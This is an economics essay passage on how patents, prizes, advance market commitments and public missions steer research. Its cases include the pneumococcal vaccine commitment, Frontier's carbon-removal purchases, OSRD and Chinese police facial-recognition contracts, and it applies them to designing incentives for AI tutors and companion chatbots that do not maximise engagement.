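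Patent law unintentionally favours late-stage cancer drugs, because a reward with a fixed deadline is worth more to companies that can show results quickly. A prize for AI products would have the same bias if it paid for improvements within three months. An AI tutor can raise next week's test score by drilling the questions, while better reasoning may take years to show up in exam results. A short deadline could also reward the wrong AI companions, because some made people feel less lonely right after a conversation but did not help over several weeks.

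A funder could pay part of a reward early and the rest after a follow-up study. If a company received $2 million after three months and another $8 million if users were still better off after three years, it would have less reason to focus on the early result. But a small company might run out of money before the second payment unless it received a grant for the long study. The product could also have changed completely by then.

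### What it costs to move a scientist

A larger market gives a company a reason to hire people with the right skills. Public funders who want more research on a topic often have to persuade existing scientists to change topics. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, lets most applicants choose their own topics but also invites proposals on particular ones. Myers (2020) used these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topics, in *The Elasticity of Science*.

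According to the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, the study used grant data from 2002 to 2009 to compare scientists' earlier work with the topics of NIH invitations. If scientists respond to an invitation far from their own field only when it offers much more money, the extra money indicates how costly they find it to switch.

Myers found that researchers need a lot of expected funding to make even a small change of topic. Expected funding is lower than the amount on offer because most applicants fail. A $2.5 million grant with a one-in-five chance of success amounts to $500,000 in expected funding. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of a "qualitatively small" change at an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding.

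Targeted grants may still be good value. The scientists who pursued them appear to have been more productive, and Myers calculates that this could more than make up for the higher cost. Scientists might also switch fields for less money if funders paid for the switch itself. Myers (2019) observes in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that almost no major funder does this. Grants pay for experiments and papers, so a scientist who spends a year learning a new field has little to show for it.

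In AI, a government could pay for the switch by funding a team of chatbot engineers to spend a year learning from psychologists how to measure benefit in long trials, without requiring a product at the end. Such a grant would suit research that patents and short-term prizes neglect. The risk is that the engineers would return to their old work with a better understanding of what keeps users attached.

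### Approval, insurance and AI

Since 1962, American law has required companies to show that a new drug works before they can sell it. Before that, they needed only minimal evidence that it was safe. Insurers or national health systems then decide whether to pay for the drug. A company can therefore profit from a growing market for depression drugs only if its drug passes a trial and someone with medical expertise agrees to buy it.

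Most chatbots face neither check. Suppose a government gave every adult a $100 voucher for AI products that support wellbeing. The drug studies suggest that companies would develop more of these products. But people would choose how to spend the vouchers, and many prefer a chatbot that flatters them, so the extra money could make engagement-driven products more profitable. The elasticities from medicine measure how research responds to a market where products have to work, so they can't be used to predict whether a larger market for chatbots would leave people better off.

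Governments could create a similar check without requiring approval for every chatbot. They could pay only for products that improve users' wellbeing in an independent trial, while allowing others to stay on sale. Health insurers could do the same for therapy chatbots. Companies would choose whether to seek this money, so the policy would interfere less with experimentation than the permission system Gans opposes.

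Requiring proof of benefit also affects which products companies develop. In Yin's model, a minimum quality standard raises the cost of entering a market, so companies abandon the smallest markets. The Orphan Drug Act was partly a remedy for this. A chatbot designed for 1,000 people with a rare disability might bring in $120,000 a year at $10 a month per user. Its maker could not afford a $500,000 trial, but the maker of a general companion chatbot with millions of users could. The government would have to pay for the trial or accept weaker evidence from the makers of small products.

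Approval also does not show that a new product is much better than the old ones. Some new vaccines, for example, mainly took customers from their rivals. Dubois and colleagues warn against using the number of new drugs to measure welfare, because the first drug for a disease may help patients far more than the fifth. A funder that wanted better AI tutors would therefore need to compare each new tutor with the best tutor already available and pay according to the improvement.

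Chatbots also change much faster than drugs. An AI company can respond to a new incentive within months, whereas a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval. But an update can also change how a chatbot behaves within weeks of its passing a trial, while a pill's active ingredient stays the same. Any test of benefit for AI products would therefore need a rule about which updates require a new trial, and companies would have a reason to describe every update as minor.

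## Purchase commitments and prizes: the record of past programmes

A government that wants proof of benefit before it pays can use an inducement prize or an advance market commitment. A prize pays a fixed sum, while a commitment pays for each unit that buyers take. Funders have tried these approaches with vaccines, carbon removal, farm machines and household appliances.

### How a promise of payment can fail

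A prize pays for any product that meets the written specification, even if nobody wants it. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) gives this as a reason to prefer purchase commitments, which pay the company a subsidy only when a buyer chooses the product.

Inventors also have to believe that the sponsor will pay. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for an instrument that could measure longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s, but he waited until 1773 for partial payment, after a bitter dispute over the conditions (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*).

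A buyer can also go back on its word by bargaining after a company has paid for research and built a factory. The buyer can push the price down to the cost of making each dose, and the company will probably accept because it can't recover what it has already spent. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and a company that expects it won't invest. A purchase commitment addresses the problem by locking the money in an account that the sponsor can't use for anything else.

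Setting the reward is difficult too. Suppose five companies have equal chances of winning a $10 million prize. Each would win $2 million on average, so if the research costs each of them $3 million, some will stay out. A $50 million prize would attract all five, but the sponsor might then pay $50 million for something that one of them would have built for $10 million.

A prize or purchase commitment may go to a company that would have done the work without it. Critics make this complaint about the first advance market commitment, which bought vaccines for poor countries.

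### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

In 2007, pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. That year, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to buy vaccines against it. A vaccine already existed for the strains common in rich countries, and *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that vaccines for the strains common in poorer countries were in late-stage trials.

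Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for low-income countries, launched the commitment in 2009. Gavi's *How it works* explains that the World Bank held the donors' money and that the target was 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply a share of this amount for ten years earned the same share of the fund. Gavi initially bought every vaccine at $7 a dose. Once a company used up its share of the fund, it had to supply the remaining doses at a "tail price" of no more than $3.50.

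For example, a company that promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of the target, would earn 15% of the fund, or $225 million. That would pay an extra $3.50 on about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of the 300 million it would supply over ten years. If the tail price stayed at $3.50, the company would receive about $1.28 billion in total, or $4.25 a dose.

Gavi's *1st supply agreements* lists five rounds of contracts.

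| Year | Companies | Doses promised per year | Tail price when signed | Money from the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | GSK and Pfizer | 60 million | $3.50 | $450 million |
| 2011 | GSK and Pfizer | 36 million | $3.50 | $270 million |
| 2013 | GSK and Pfizer | 50 million | $3.40 | $375 million |
| 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | $2.95 | $142.5 million |
| 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10 million | $2.00 | $75 million |

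Together, the companies promised 175 million doses a year at full supply and earned about $1.31 billion from the fund. The last contracts run until 2029. UNICEF, which buys the vaccines for Gavi, awarded less than the full forecast demand in the first four rounds so that new manufacturers could compete for the rest.

Supply of the pneumococcal vaccine grew from 3 million doses in 2010 to 150 million in 2017, according to Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), the French edition of an independent evaluation. By 2018, nearly half of the children in the 73 eligible countries received all three doses, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Coverage has continued to rise. Secure PCV Collaborators' *Historic Milestone* reports that 71% of the world's infants received three doses in 2025, including 97% in India, which adopted the vaccine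 only in 2017. Serum has since cut its price to $1.55.

### Faster research or more factories

The first official aim of the commitment was to speed up vaccine development, but there is little evidence that it did. An evaluation for Gavi in 2015 found that two suitable vaccines were already at an advanced stage when donors chose the disease. Manufacturers with earlier-stage vaccines had not moved faster, partly because of technical and regulatory problems. The 2021 evaluation reached a similar conclusion. Serum's vaccine arrived five years later than planned, and the manufacturers interviewed did not say the commitment had accelerated their research. The 73 countries made up only about 10% of the world market by value, so richer countries probably had more influence on research plans.

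*Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, argues that donors chose the wrong disease for this purpose. Poor countries lacked the existing vaccine because it was expensive, not because companies had neglected the research. However, the commitment did encourage Pfizer and GSK to develop four-dose vials, which required new formulations and clinical studies and made the vaccine cheaper to supply.

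The commitment probably had a greater effect on production. GSK and Pfizer invested about $500 million to expand their capacity, although the 2021 evaluation found that they had planned at least part of the expansion before the commitment began.

Kremer and colleagues estimated what would have happened without the advance commitment by looking at the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without one. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. If pneumococcal coverage had followed the slower rotavirus path, 67 million fewer infants would have received the vaccine. But the two vaccines differed in other ways, and Gavi notes that countries might have wanted the pneumococcal vaccine anyway because the disease kills so many children. Kremer and colleagues, who had helped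 design the commitment, acknowledge that they have no valid comparison for the programme as a whole. They argue that the vaccine saved so many lives for its cost that even a small chance of speeding up its adoption justified the money.

More capacity did not prevent shortages. According to MSF, supply fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. MSF blames early forecasts that were too low, because companies built only enough capacity to fulfil their contracts. The 2021 evaluation, by contrast, found that Gavi and UNICEF repeatedly overestimated how much countries would order and how soon. Manufacturers were left with unsold stock and lost confidence in the forecasts. Demand may have exceeded the forecasts at first and fallen short later. Either way, a sponsor can leave the choice of technology to companies, but it still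 has to predict what buyers will want years ahead.

### Whether the price was too high

Pfizer and GSK earned 82% of the fund, and MSF argues that they made more profit than was needed to get them to take part. The designers had little information about production costs and might have set a lower price cap with better data.

Kremer and colleagues reply that the relevant figure is the lowest price a company would accept, which may be well above its production cost. A company might worry, for instance, that selling cheaply to poor countries would lead richer ones to demand a discount. Offering too little is also worse than offering too much, because it can leave children without a vaccine rather than just waste money. They calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if there was even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse the lower price. That percentage depends heavily on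 what else the savings could have bought. They also concede that at least one of the companies would probably have accepted less than $3.50, since both continued to supply the vaccine at $2.90.

The rules gave companies little reason to compete on price. A company's share of the fund depended on how many doses it promised, so Serum would have earned $75 million for its 10 million doses a year whether its tail price was $2 or $3.50. The designers expected a new manufacturer to bring prices down sooner. Serum was late, so Pfizer and GSK were the programme's only suppliers for a decade.

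### Nearly finished products and distant ones

The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster originally proposed advance market commitments for vaccines that did not yet exist, such as one against malaria. Donors chose a nearly finished vaccine instead, perhaps because they wanted a quick success. Companies with a product close to market also have more reason to lobby than those with only an early idea. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several commitments together, so that politicians can point to early results from some while companies work on the others.

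In their formal model, Kremer and colleagues show that the two kinds of product need different contracts. If a vaccine is nearly ready, the sponsor mainly wants the company to build enough capacity, and an extra payment on each dose may not achieve this. Suppose one company can collect an extra $3.50 a dose from a $1.5 billion fund. Doubling its capacity would let it collect the money sooner but wouldn't increase the total. If the unspent money earns interest, the slower payments are worth just as much to the company, so it has no reason to build the extra capacity. Tying each company's share of the fund to the capacity it promises, as the pneumococcal commitment did, solves this problem.

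For a distant product, the company first has to decide whether to do the research at all, so the size of the fund matters more than how it pays out. In the model, the company invests if

π + βF ≥ R.

R is the cost of research, π is the profit the company would make on the vaccine without a fund, before paying for the research, and F is the size of the fund. β is the company's share of the gains when it bargains with the sponsor. The sponsor recovers the rest of the fund through better terms. If research costs $500 million, the company would make $100 million without a fund, and β is one half, the fund has to be at least $800 million. The company would keep $400 million of that, just enough to cover the difference between the research cost and the $100 million.

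It is also difficult to write a specification years in advance that excludes every useless product. A company might spend nothing on research and offer a vaccine that technically qualifies but does not work. Since the money is locked in the fund, the sponsor would gain more by agreeing to the purchase and bargaining for a share than by leaving the money unspent. The company would make $400 million from the useless vaccine but only break even on one that worked.

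Kremer and colleagues would solve this by having the country that receives the vaccine pay a small part of the price, a contribution they call a "kill switch". A country has no reason to pay even a few cents for a vaccine that doesn't work, and without its purchase the company gets no subsidy.

For this to work, the buyer has to recognise a bad product. Chatbot users might not, since people in the sycophancy experiments preferred the chatbot that flattered them. A user who paid $5 towards a flattering companion would trigger the subsidy instead of stopping it. A school or health insurer that could see the results of a trial would be a better buyer.

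The pneumococcal programme's main effect was also to increase production capacity, which is rarely the main obstacle for software. A company that has built a good AI tutor can supply another million students by renting more computing power. A purchase commitment for AI would have to change research, and there is only weak evidence that the pneumococcal commitment did.

### Frontier's carbon-removal purchases

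Frontier is a group of companies that pay others to take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it permanently. It tests whether a promise to buy can speed up less mature technology. It began in 2022 with a plan to buy $1 billion of carbon removal by 2030. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) announced further money from buyers including Stripe, Google and Anthropic, bringing the total commitment to $1.8 billion.

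Frontier offers two kinds of contract. Early-stage companies can receive about $250,000 to $1.5 million in advance for a small amount of carbon removal. Frontier calls these payments prepurchases, but they work much like push funding. More mature companies can get offtake contracts worth about $10 million to $50 million, which pay an agreed price per tonne only on delivery. Frontier plans to spend most of its money on these. In 2025 offtakes made up $254 million of the $264 million it contracted, according to Frontier's *Annual update 2025*.

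By October 2026 Frontier had contracted $679 million for about 1.84 million tonnes of carbon dioxide removal, at an average of $370 a tonne. Frontier's *Progress* (2026) shows that companies had delivered 91,837 of those tonnes, or 5%. Frontier warns that some of the rest may arrive late or not at all. Its buyers would lose little money, because offtake agreements pay on delivery, but the carbon dioxide would stay in the air.

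Deliveries roughly doubled to about 23,000 tonnes in 2025, and the companies forecast more than 50,000 for 2026. If deliveries kept doubling every year, the companies would fulfil the existing contracts in about 2031. That would require new plants to work at a much larger scale than today's. In 2025 the companies started building capacity to remove another 1.4 million tonnes a year.

It is harder to tell how much of this growth Frontier caused. Frontier's *Annual update 2024* reports that its buyers were the first customers of 26 of the 33 companies that received prepurchases, and signed the first offtake with 9 of 11. This suggests Frontier often bought before anyone else was willing to, although some might have found another customer a few months later. The number of carbon-removal companies has grown from about a dozen in 2022 to hundreds, but several governments also passed laws supporting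 demand during those years. No evaluation has compared Frontier's companies with similar ones that it turned down.

Frontier now thinks the main uncertainty is whether enough customers will follow. It plans to put most of the new money into 10 to 15 larger contracts, some lasting until 2040, and to favour places where a law or government budget is likely to fund carbon removal later. Poor countries wanted the pneumococcal vaccine for their own children, but a company that pays to remove carbon dioxide gets only a tiny part of the benefit. Without lasting public support, the market could shrink when Frontier's money runs out. Schools already have a reason to pay for tutoring that works, so a commitment for AI tutors would be less exposed to this problem.

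### Prizes for farm machines

The best statistical evidence on inducement prizes comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England. Between 1839 and 1939 the society received 15,032 entries at its annual shows and made 1,986 awards. It usually announced the prize categories a year ahead. Engineers then tested the machines, for instance by measuring how much force it took to pull each plough. Outsiders paid an entry fee, which the society refunded if their invention was new.

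Brunt and colleagues matched the prizes to British patents. They counted the patents filed in each category of machine and used renewal fee payments to identify the more valuable ones, since few people pay to keep a worthless patent. Categories with prizes attracted more entries and more patents.

There is good evidence that the prizes themselves encouraged invention. That pattern could also have arisen if the society chose categories where inventors were already making progress, but from 1856 to 1872 it followed a fixed rotation among three groups of machines, and the effects of cash prizes and gold medals were even larger in those years. The rotation also gave inventors longer notice, which may have contributed to the larger effects.

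Medals had more influence than money. The average cash prize was only about a third of the price of a winning machine, so few inventors can have entered for the cash alone. A medal showed farmers that an independent engineer had tested and approved the machine. The society protected the medals' reputation by withholding awards when no entry was good enough. In 1877 it withheld the gold medal offered for a machine that bound sheaves of corn, and an improved entry from the American maker Cyrus McCormick won it the next year.

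Brunt and colleagues found that inventors were not significantly more likely to switch to a different category of machine when the society announced a prize. Patents also rose among people who never entered the contests, perhaps because the prizes showed them which problems mattered. In the 2011 working paper, Brunt and colleagues concluded that redirection of inventors from other fields could not explain the increase. In the abstract of the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), they write more cautiously that redirection explains it "only partly". As with Finkelstein's vaccine policies, research on the chosen problem seems to have grown mostly without reducing research elsewhere.

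A medal for AI products might influence parents and schools in the same way, but the testing would be slower. An engineer could see within a day whether a reaper cut corn, while a trial of a companion chatbot may need months to detect a change in loneliness. Even the society's machine trials cost about £2,000 a year in 1878, and the expense was a major reason it later held fewer of them.

### Refrigerators and light bulbs

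In the early 1990s a group of American electricity utilities offered about $30 million for a refrigerator that used much less electricity than the law required and contained no CFCs. The winner would receive the money as it sold the refrigerators in the utilities' territories. Whirlpool won in 1993 and met the technical requirements, but it sold fewer refrigerators than planned and did not collect the full amount. Shoppers care about size, layout and price as well as electricity use, and the contest covered only some of these.

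The US Department of Energy's L Prize offered $10 million for an efficient LED replacement for the ordinary 60-watt light bulb. Philips won in 2011 with a bulb that used less than 10 watts. The bulb cost about $50 when it reached shops the next year, and slightly less efficient LED bulbs were much cheaper. The prize did not depend on how many bulbs Philips sold.

In the refrigerator contest, the utilities paid only for refrigerators that sold, so the manufacturer bore the risk of poor sales, whereas the public bore that risk under the L Prize. But paying by sales would be dangerous for a companion chatbot, because the features that keep users attached can also increase sales. Paying by sales works better when the product has first passed a test of benefit and someone other than the user decides whether to buy it.

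### Prizes for AI

Organisations have already used prizes to steer AI research. The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, asked teams to build systems that find and repair flaws in software. Team Atlanta won the $4 million first prize in 2025. The organisers could plant known flaws in the software and count how many each system found, which made the results easy to judge.

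The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models performed worse than smaller ones. The judges awarded 11 third prizes but found that no entry met the standard for a first or second prize. The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition rewarded new tests of AI safety. Simon Johnson, who co-wrote the advertising tax proposal, has suggested prizes for AI that assists workers.

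None of these programmes addressed engagement. No funder appears to have offered a prize or purchase commitment for a chatbot that benefits its users without being designed to hold their attention, so there is no direct evidence of how AI companies would respond to one.

### A purchase commitment for an AI tutor

A school system could make such a commitment, because it buys for many students and already runs exams. The following terms are illustrative.

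| Term | What the school system promises or requires |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Up to 100,000 student licences a year for four years |
| Price | $25 per student per year, of which each school pays $5 from its own budget |
| Learning test | A year-long trial in 200 schools, which an independent evaluator assigns at random to the new tutor or the best one already on sale |
| Pass mark | Average scores at least 0.10 standard deviations higher, on an exam three months after students stop using the tutor |
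| Conduct | No streaks, unprompted messages, claims of friendship or attempts to delay a goodbye, and no training to increase session length or return visits |
| Payment | $17 during the year and $8 after a follow-up exam in a random sample of schools confirms the gain |

A gain of 0.10 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile. The evaluator would include every student in the schools assigned to each tutor, even those who stopped using it. Otherwise a tutor that drove away struggling students could appear to raise the average.

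The price has to be high enough to cover the risk of failure. Suppose development costs $3 million, the company has a 60% chance of passing, and running the tutor costs $12 per student per year. At $25, a successful company would earn $5.2 million over four years before development costs. Given the chance of failure, expected earnings would be $3.1 million, just enough to justify the attempt. At $22 they would be $2.4 million, and no company would start. At $30 they would be $4.3 million, but the licences would cost $2 million more than at $25. As with vaccines, it may be safer to offer slightly too much than too little.

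The schools' $5 contribution is the kill switch, since a head teacher who found the tutor useless could refuse to pay. But this means the company might sell far fewer than 100,000 licences. The school system could guarantee a minimum order of, say, 40,000, but it would then have to pay for those licences even if no school wanted them. Gavi made a similar compromise, with standard purchase guarantees of 20%, 15% and 10% in the first three years of a contract.

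Small companies might also struggle to wait for payment. Gavi's newer scheme for African vaccine makers pays one amount when a vaccine passes the World Health Organization's quality review and another for each dose delivered (Gavi, 2025). The school system could pay $1 million when a tutor passes the trial and reduce the later payments by $1 million in total.

A seller could try to game these terms in several ways:

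- **Drilling for the exam.** The tutor could teach students to answer predictable questions without improving their understanding. The evaluator could reduce this by writing new questions and including problems of an unfamiliar kind.
- **Entering many versions.** If a useless tutor had a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that entered ten independent versions would have a 40% chance that at least one passed. Each company should therefore get one attempt a year.
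- **Adding human help.** Company staff could visit the trial schools and coach teachers, so that the results depended on support that other schools would not get. The evaluator would have to limit support to what the licence includes.
- **Changing the tutor afterwards.** The company could replace the approved model with a cheaper one. If students then failed the follow-up exam, its margin would fall from $13 to $5 per student, which might not be enough of a penalty if the cheaper model saved more than $8.
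- **Moving the engagement features elsewhere.** The school version could obey every conduct rule while introducing students to a character who also appears in the company's companion app.

Moving the features elsewhere may be the hardest of these to prevent. If 10% of the 100,000 students later paid $10 a month for the companion app, the app would bring in $1.2 million a year, nearly as much as the $1.3 million the company would earn on the school licences after running costs. The school system would have helped create the kind of product it wanted to avoid. The contract could forbid the company from using the character or students' data in other products, but students could still look up the company themselves.

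The conduct rules could also exclude features that help students learn. A daily reminder to practise French is designed to increase use, but a student may need regular practice. The school system could let teachers set reminders but bar the company from sending its own, so that the person deciding earns nothing from extra use.

The commitment of $10 million over four years might persuade a start-up to build the tutor, but it is less than 0.03% of OpenAI's projected revenue for 2026 alone. To interest the largest companies, many school systems would have to agree on one trial and pool their purchases. A hundred systems of the same size could offer $1 billion, though companies would then have much more reason to lobby over what the exam should test.

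## Public missions and government purchasing: the record of past programmes

When a school system promises to buy an AI tutor, it leaves the research to interested companies. In a mission-oriented programme, the government also funds and coordinates the research. The United States took this approach to radar during the Second World War and later to landing astronauts on the Moon.

### Mazzucato's case and Acemoglu's objection

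In *Mission-oriented innovation policies* (2018), the economist Mariana Mazzucato, the best-known advocate of missions, argues that they have to create and shape markets at least as much as they fix them. She says public agencies have often taken the early risks on a new technology, and private companies invested only once they could see a market for it. Many economists, by contrast, think governments should support research only where markets fail, for instance because a company can't profit from basic science that anyone may use.

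Acemoglu also wants to change the direction of research, but he assumes that competing companies and scientists are best at trying out new methods, and he explicitly rejects Mazzucato's view that governments can be as good at innovation as the private sector. He would limit policy to correcting distortions that researchers can measure. As evidence against top-down research, he cites studies finding that Chinese government incentives for academics distorted their choice of topics and that recent Chinese industrial policy did not make firms more productive. He finds the evidence more convincing for policies that supported a broad sector, such as heavy and chemical industries in South Korea.

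Applied to engagement, Acemoglu's approach would tax the harm that companion chatbots do and let companies find alternatives. A government following Mazzucato might instead set out to get every struggling ten-year-old reading at the expected level within five years, then fund, test and buy AI tutors to do it. Officials would need an estimate of harm that nobody has yet made to set the tax, whereas for the mission they would have to choose a worthwhile goal and recognise progress toward it.

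One of the distortions Acemoglu lists supports the case for missions. Companies may fail to coordinate on a better kind of technology because each waits for the others. For example, a company might not build an AI tutor that uses school records until schools keep them in a common format, while schools might see no reason to change their records until such a tutor exists. A government could get both to act. Acemoglu leaves this problem out of his estimates, partly because it is hard to know whether an untried technology would be better.

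### Wartime research contracts

The strongest evidence that a mission can redirect research comes from the Second World War. Between 1940 and 1945, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. The work contributed to radar, mass-produced penicillin, rockets and early computing. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

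Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, examined what happened after funding from the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) ended. They treated each technology in each county as a separate cluster. One cluster was electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research. They compared clusters where OSRD had funded a large share of patents in the 1940s with those where it had funded few or none.

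Patenting in these clusters had followed similar trends before the war. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than those without OSRD funding. In Middlesex, electronics patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and fell back briefly afterwards, but by 1960 they were ten times their prewar level.

This growth came from new companies that started near the wartime research and others that moved there, which made these places more attractive to other companies. The firms and inventors who had worked for OSRD do not account for it. Later government funding helped but was not essential.

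American research as a whole also made a lasting shift toward electronics and communications. After the war, patenting in the fields OSRD had funded diverged sharply between the United States and other countries, although the comparison is imperfect because the war had damaged many of those countries' economies. Acemoglu's estimates for automation, health care and energy imply instead that research drifts back once support ends. OSRD's effect may have lasted longer because the wartime effort it belonged to funded such a large share of research, and because OSRD quickly advanced technologies that were still young.

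OSRD also had an unusually clear customer in the military, which knew what it needed and would use the results at once. OSRD's central laboratories brought researchers and manufacturers together with the military. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat argue that parts of this model remain useful, especially in crises, but warn against applying it too widely. A mission for AI tutors, by contrast, would have to satisfy thousands of schools that disagree about how to teach.

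During the war, Senator Harley Kilgore objected that OSRD's money went mainly to big companies and a few universities, and that many contracts let them keep the patents on research the public had paid for. He wanted the public to own those patents and the money to be spread more widely. Vannevar Bush, who ran OSRD, wanted the money to go to the best scientists, with as little political direction as possible.

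A public AI programme would face a similar choice about ownership. If a company kept the rights to a publicly funded tutor, it could reuse the model in an engagement-driven app. If the government released the model to everyone, other schools could use it for free, but so could the makers of companion chatbots.

### The space programme

Supporters of ambitious public research often say it pays for itself through wider economic growth. The American space programme is a good test of this claim, but its contracts may have gone to places that would have grown anyway. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, therefore needed to separate the effects of the spending from growth already under way.

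Researchers used declassified CIA documents to work out which technologies mattered in the space race. According to the American Economic Association, this let them identify the industries and counties that had specialised in those technologies before the race began. The method does not depend on NASA's decisions about where to send its money (Florida State University, 2026). The researchers then followed American manufacturing from 1947 to 1992.

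Research by NASA's contractors increased output, employment and investment in space-related manufacturing. But Kantor and Whalley found no long-term gains in productivity and conclude that the programme had "only modest" economic effects. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), an earlier version of their paper, had called the effects "meaningful".

The space programme achieved its goal of landing people on the Moon without making the rest of the economy much more productive. A government planning a mission for AI should therefore be able to justify the cost by the intended benefit, such as better reading, without relying on spin-offs.

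### Open calls and specified topics

Even with a clear goal, officials have to decide how closely to specify what they want. The US Air Force, which gives research awards to small firms through the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), traditionally described the technology it wanted in detail. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* quotes one topic, "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials." In 2018 the Air Force also began running open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology.

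*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared firms that narrowly won an award with firms that narrowly missed one. Suppose the Air Force funds every proposal that scores at least 70. A firm that scores 71 is probably much like one that scores 69, so if firms just above the cutoff do better afterwards, the award is the likely cause.

Open awards led to more venture capital and patents. Winners also received more defence contracts from outside SBIR, which *Opening up Military Innovation* uses as a measure of whether the military adopted their technology. Awards for specified topics had no positive effect on new technology, but they tied firms more closely to the SBIR programme.

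Open calls also attracted different firms. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2021) reports that the winners were almost ten years younger on average than other applicants, about half the size, and less likely to have worked with the Defense Department. Howell and colleagues found evidence that openness also helped for other reasons.

Small grants can also work well when a new firm has an idea but no money to test it. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) found that an early-stage grant from the US Department of Energy roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. The money seems to have helped mainly by paying for prototypes.

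These results suggest that a public programme for AI should let companies choose their methods but decide for itself how to measure success. An open call for AI that helps children read could attract ideas officials had not considered, such as a tool that advises teachers and never talks to the children. But if companies could also choose the measure, many would probably choose daily use, because they already track it.

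### Operation Warp Speed

In 2020 the American government combined push and pull funding in Operation Warp Speed, its programme for COVID-19 vaccines. It had three main parts:

- **Parallel bets.** The government backed several vaccines based on different technologies. If each had a 40% chance of success, any one of them would probably fail, but at least one of six would succeed about 95% of the time. This assumes that their chances were independent. The real odds would be worse if one problem could defeat them all, and most of the vaccines targeted the same protein on the virus.
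- **Early manufacturing.** The government paid for production to start before the trials had finished. A company would normally wait, because it would have to throw the doses away if the vaccine failed.
- **Guaranteed purchases.** The government agreed in advance to buy doses. Pfizer took no money from the programme to develop its vaccine, but it did sign a purchase agreement.

American regulators authorised the first vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

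Several conditions made this speed possible. Scientists had already spent years studying related viruses and the technology behind the first vaccines. The virus was so widespread that large trials could show within months whether a vaccine prevented illness. Delay caused so many deaths that it was clearly worth spending money on vaccines that might fail. The government was also ready to buy enough vaccine for the whole population.

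Funding several competing products at once would be the easiest part to copy for AI. A government could fund six AI tutors, test them in different schools and stop paying for those that didn't help. Early manufacturing matters little for software. More spending wouldn't shorten the trials, since measuring learning would still take about a school year. For companion chatbots, people would first have to agree on what counts as success.

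### Chinese police contracts for facial recognition

The most direct evidence that a government can steer AI comes from China, where police forces buy facial-recognition software from private firms. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman identified 7,837 facial-recognition firms and searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found that 1,095 of the firms had won at least one.

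Facial-recognition systems need a huge number of face pictures to learn from, and the Chinese police have more of them than any company. In 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A firm might use such images, or an algorithm trained on them, to build a commercial product that tracks shoppers through a store.

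Beraja and colleagues compared firms that had won police contracts with one another, because winners tend to be older and better funded than other firms, which could make a comparison between the two groups misleading. They called a contract data-rich if the local government had bought more surveillance cameras per resident than the median, and data-scarce if it had bought fewer. Both kinds of contract bring money and government connections, but a data-rich one should also give the firm more images to learn from.

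The researchers then counted the software each firm registered before and after its first police contract, and used a neural network to sort the products by intended customer. Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts produced about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones, an increase of 20.2% over their earlier output. They also produced 2.9 more products for government, an increase of 51.9%.

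The two groups' output had followed similar paths beforehand. The result was much the same when the researchers excluded contracts with Beijing and Shanghai, or accounted for contract size and local incomes. The number of products is a rough measure, though, since it doesn't show how useful each one was. The neural network also identified the intended customer correctly only about 72% of the time.

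Government purchasing may matter more than the data. Firms with data-scarce contracts released about 5.8 additional commercial products in the three years after winning them. This estimate is less reliable than the comparison between the two kinds of contract, because a firm may seek government work just as it is about to expand for other reasons.

Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, question whether firms can use government data in commercial products. They examined a contract under which Yitu, a leading facial-recognition firm, supplied a system to railway police. Yitu had to hand over the source code without keeping a copy, return the police data and delete it from its systems. Cheng and Lim report that AI firms often rely on public, synthetic or privately collected data instead.

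Their evidence comes from a few contracts and shows only what the firms promised to do. It also doesn't explain why firms with data-rich contracts went on to produce more software. The firms may have kept some benefit from the data despite the rules, or their engineers may have learned more from working on larger systems. Either way, government contracts seem to have increased private AI development.

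### Power to steer and the choice of aim

Chinese police contracts steered AI toward surveillance. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that police bought more facial-recognition software after local unrest. Weather that usually makes protests more likely led to less unrest where police had already bought more of the software, which suggests that the technology helped suppress protest.

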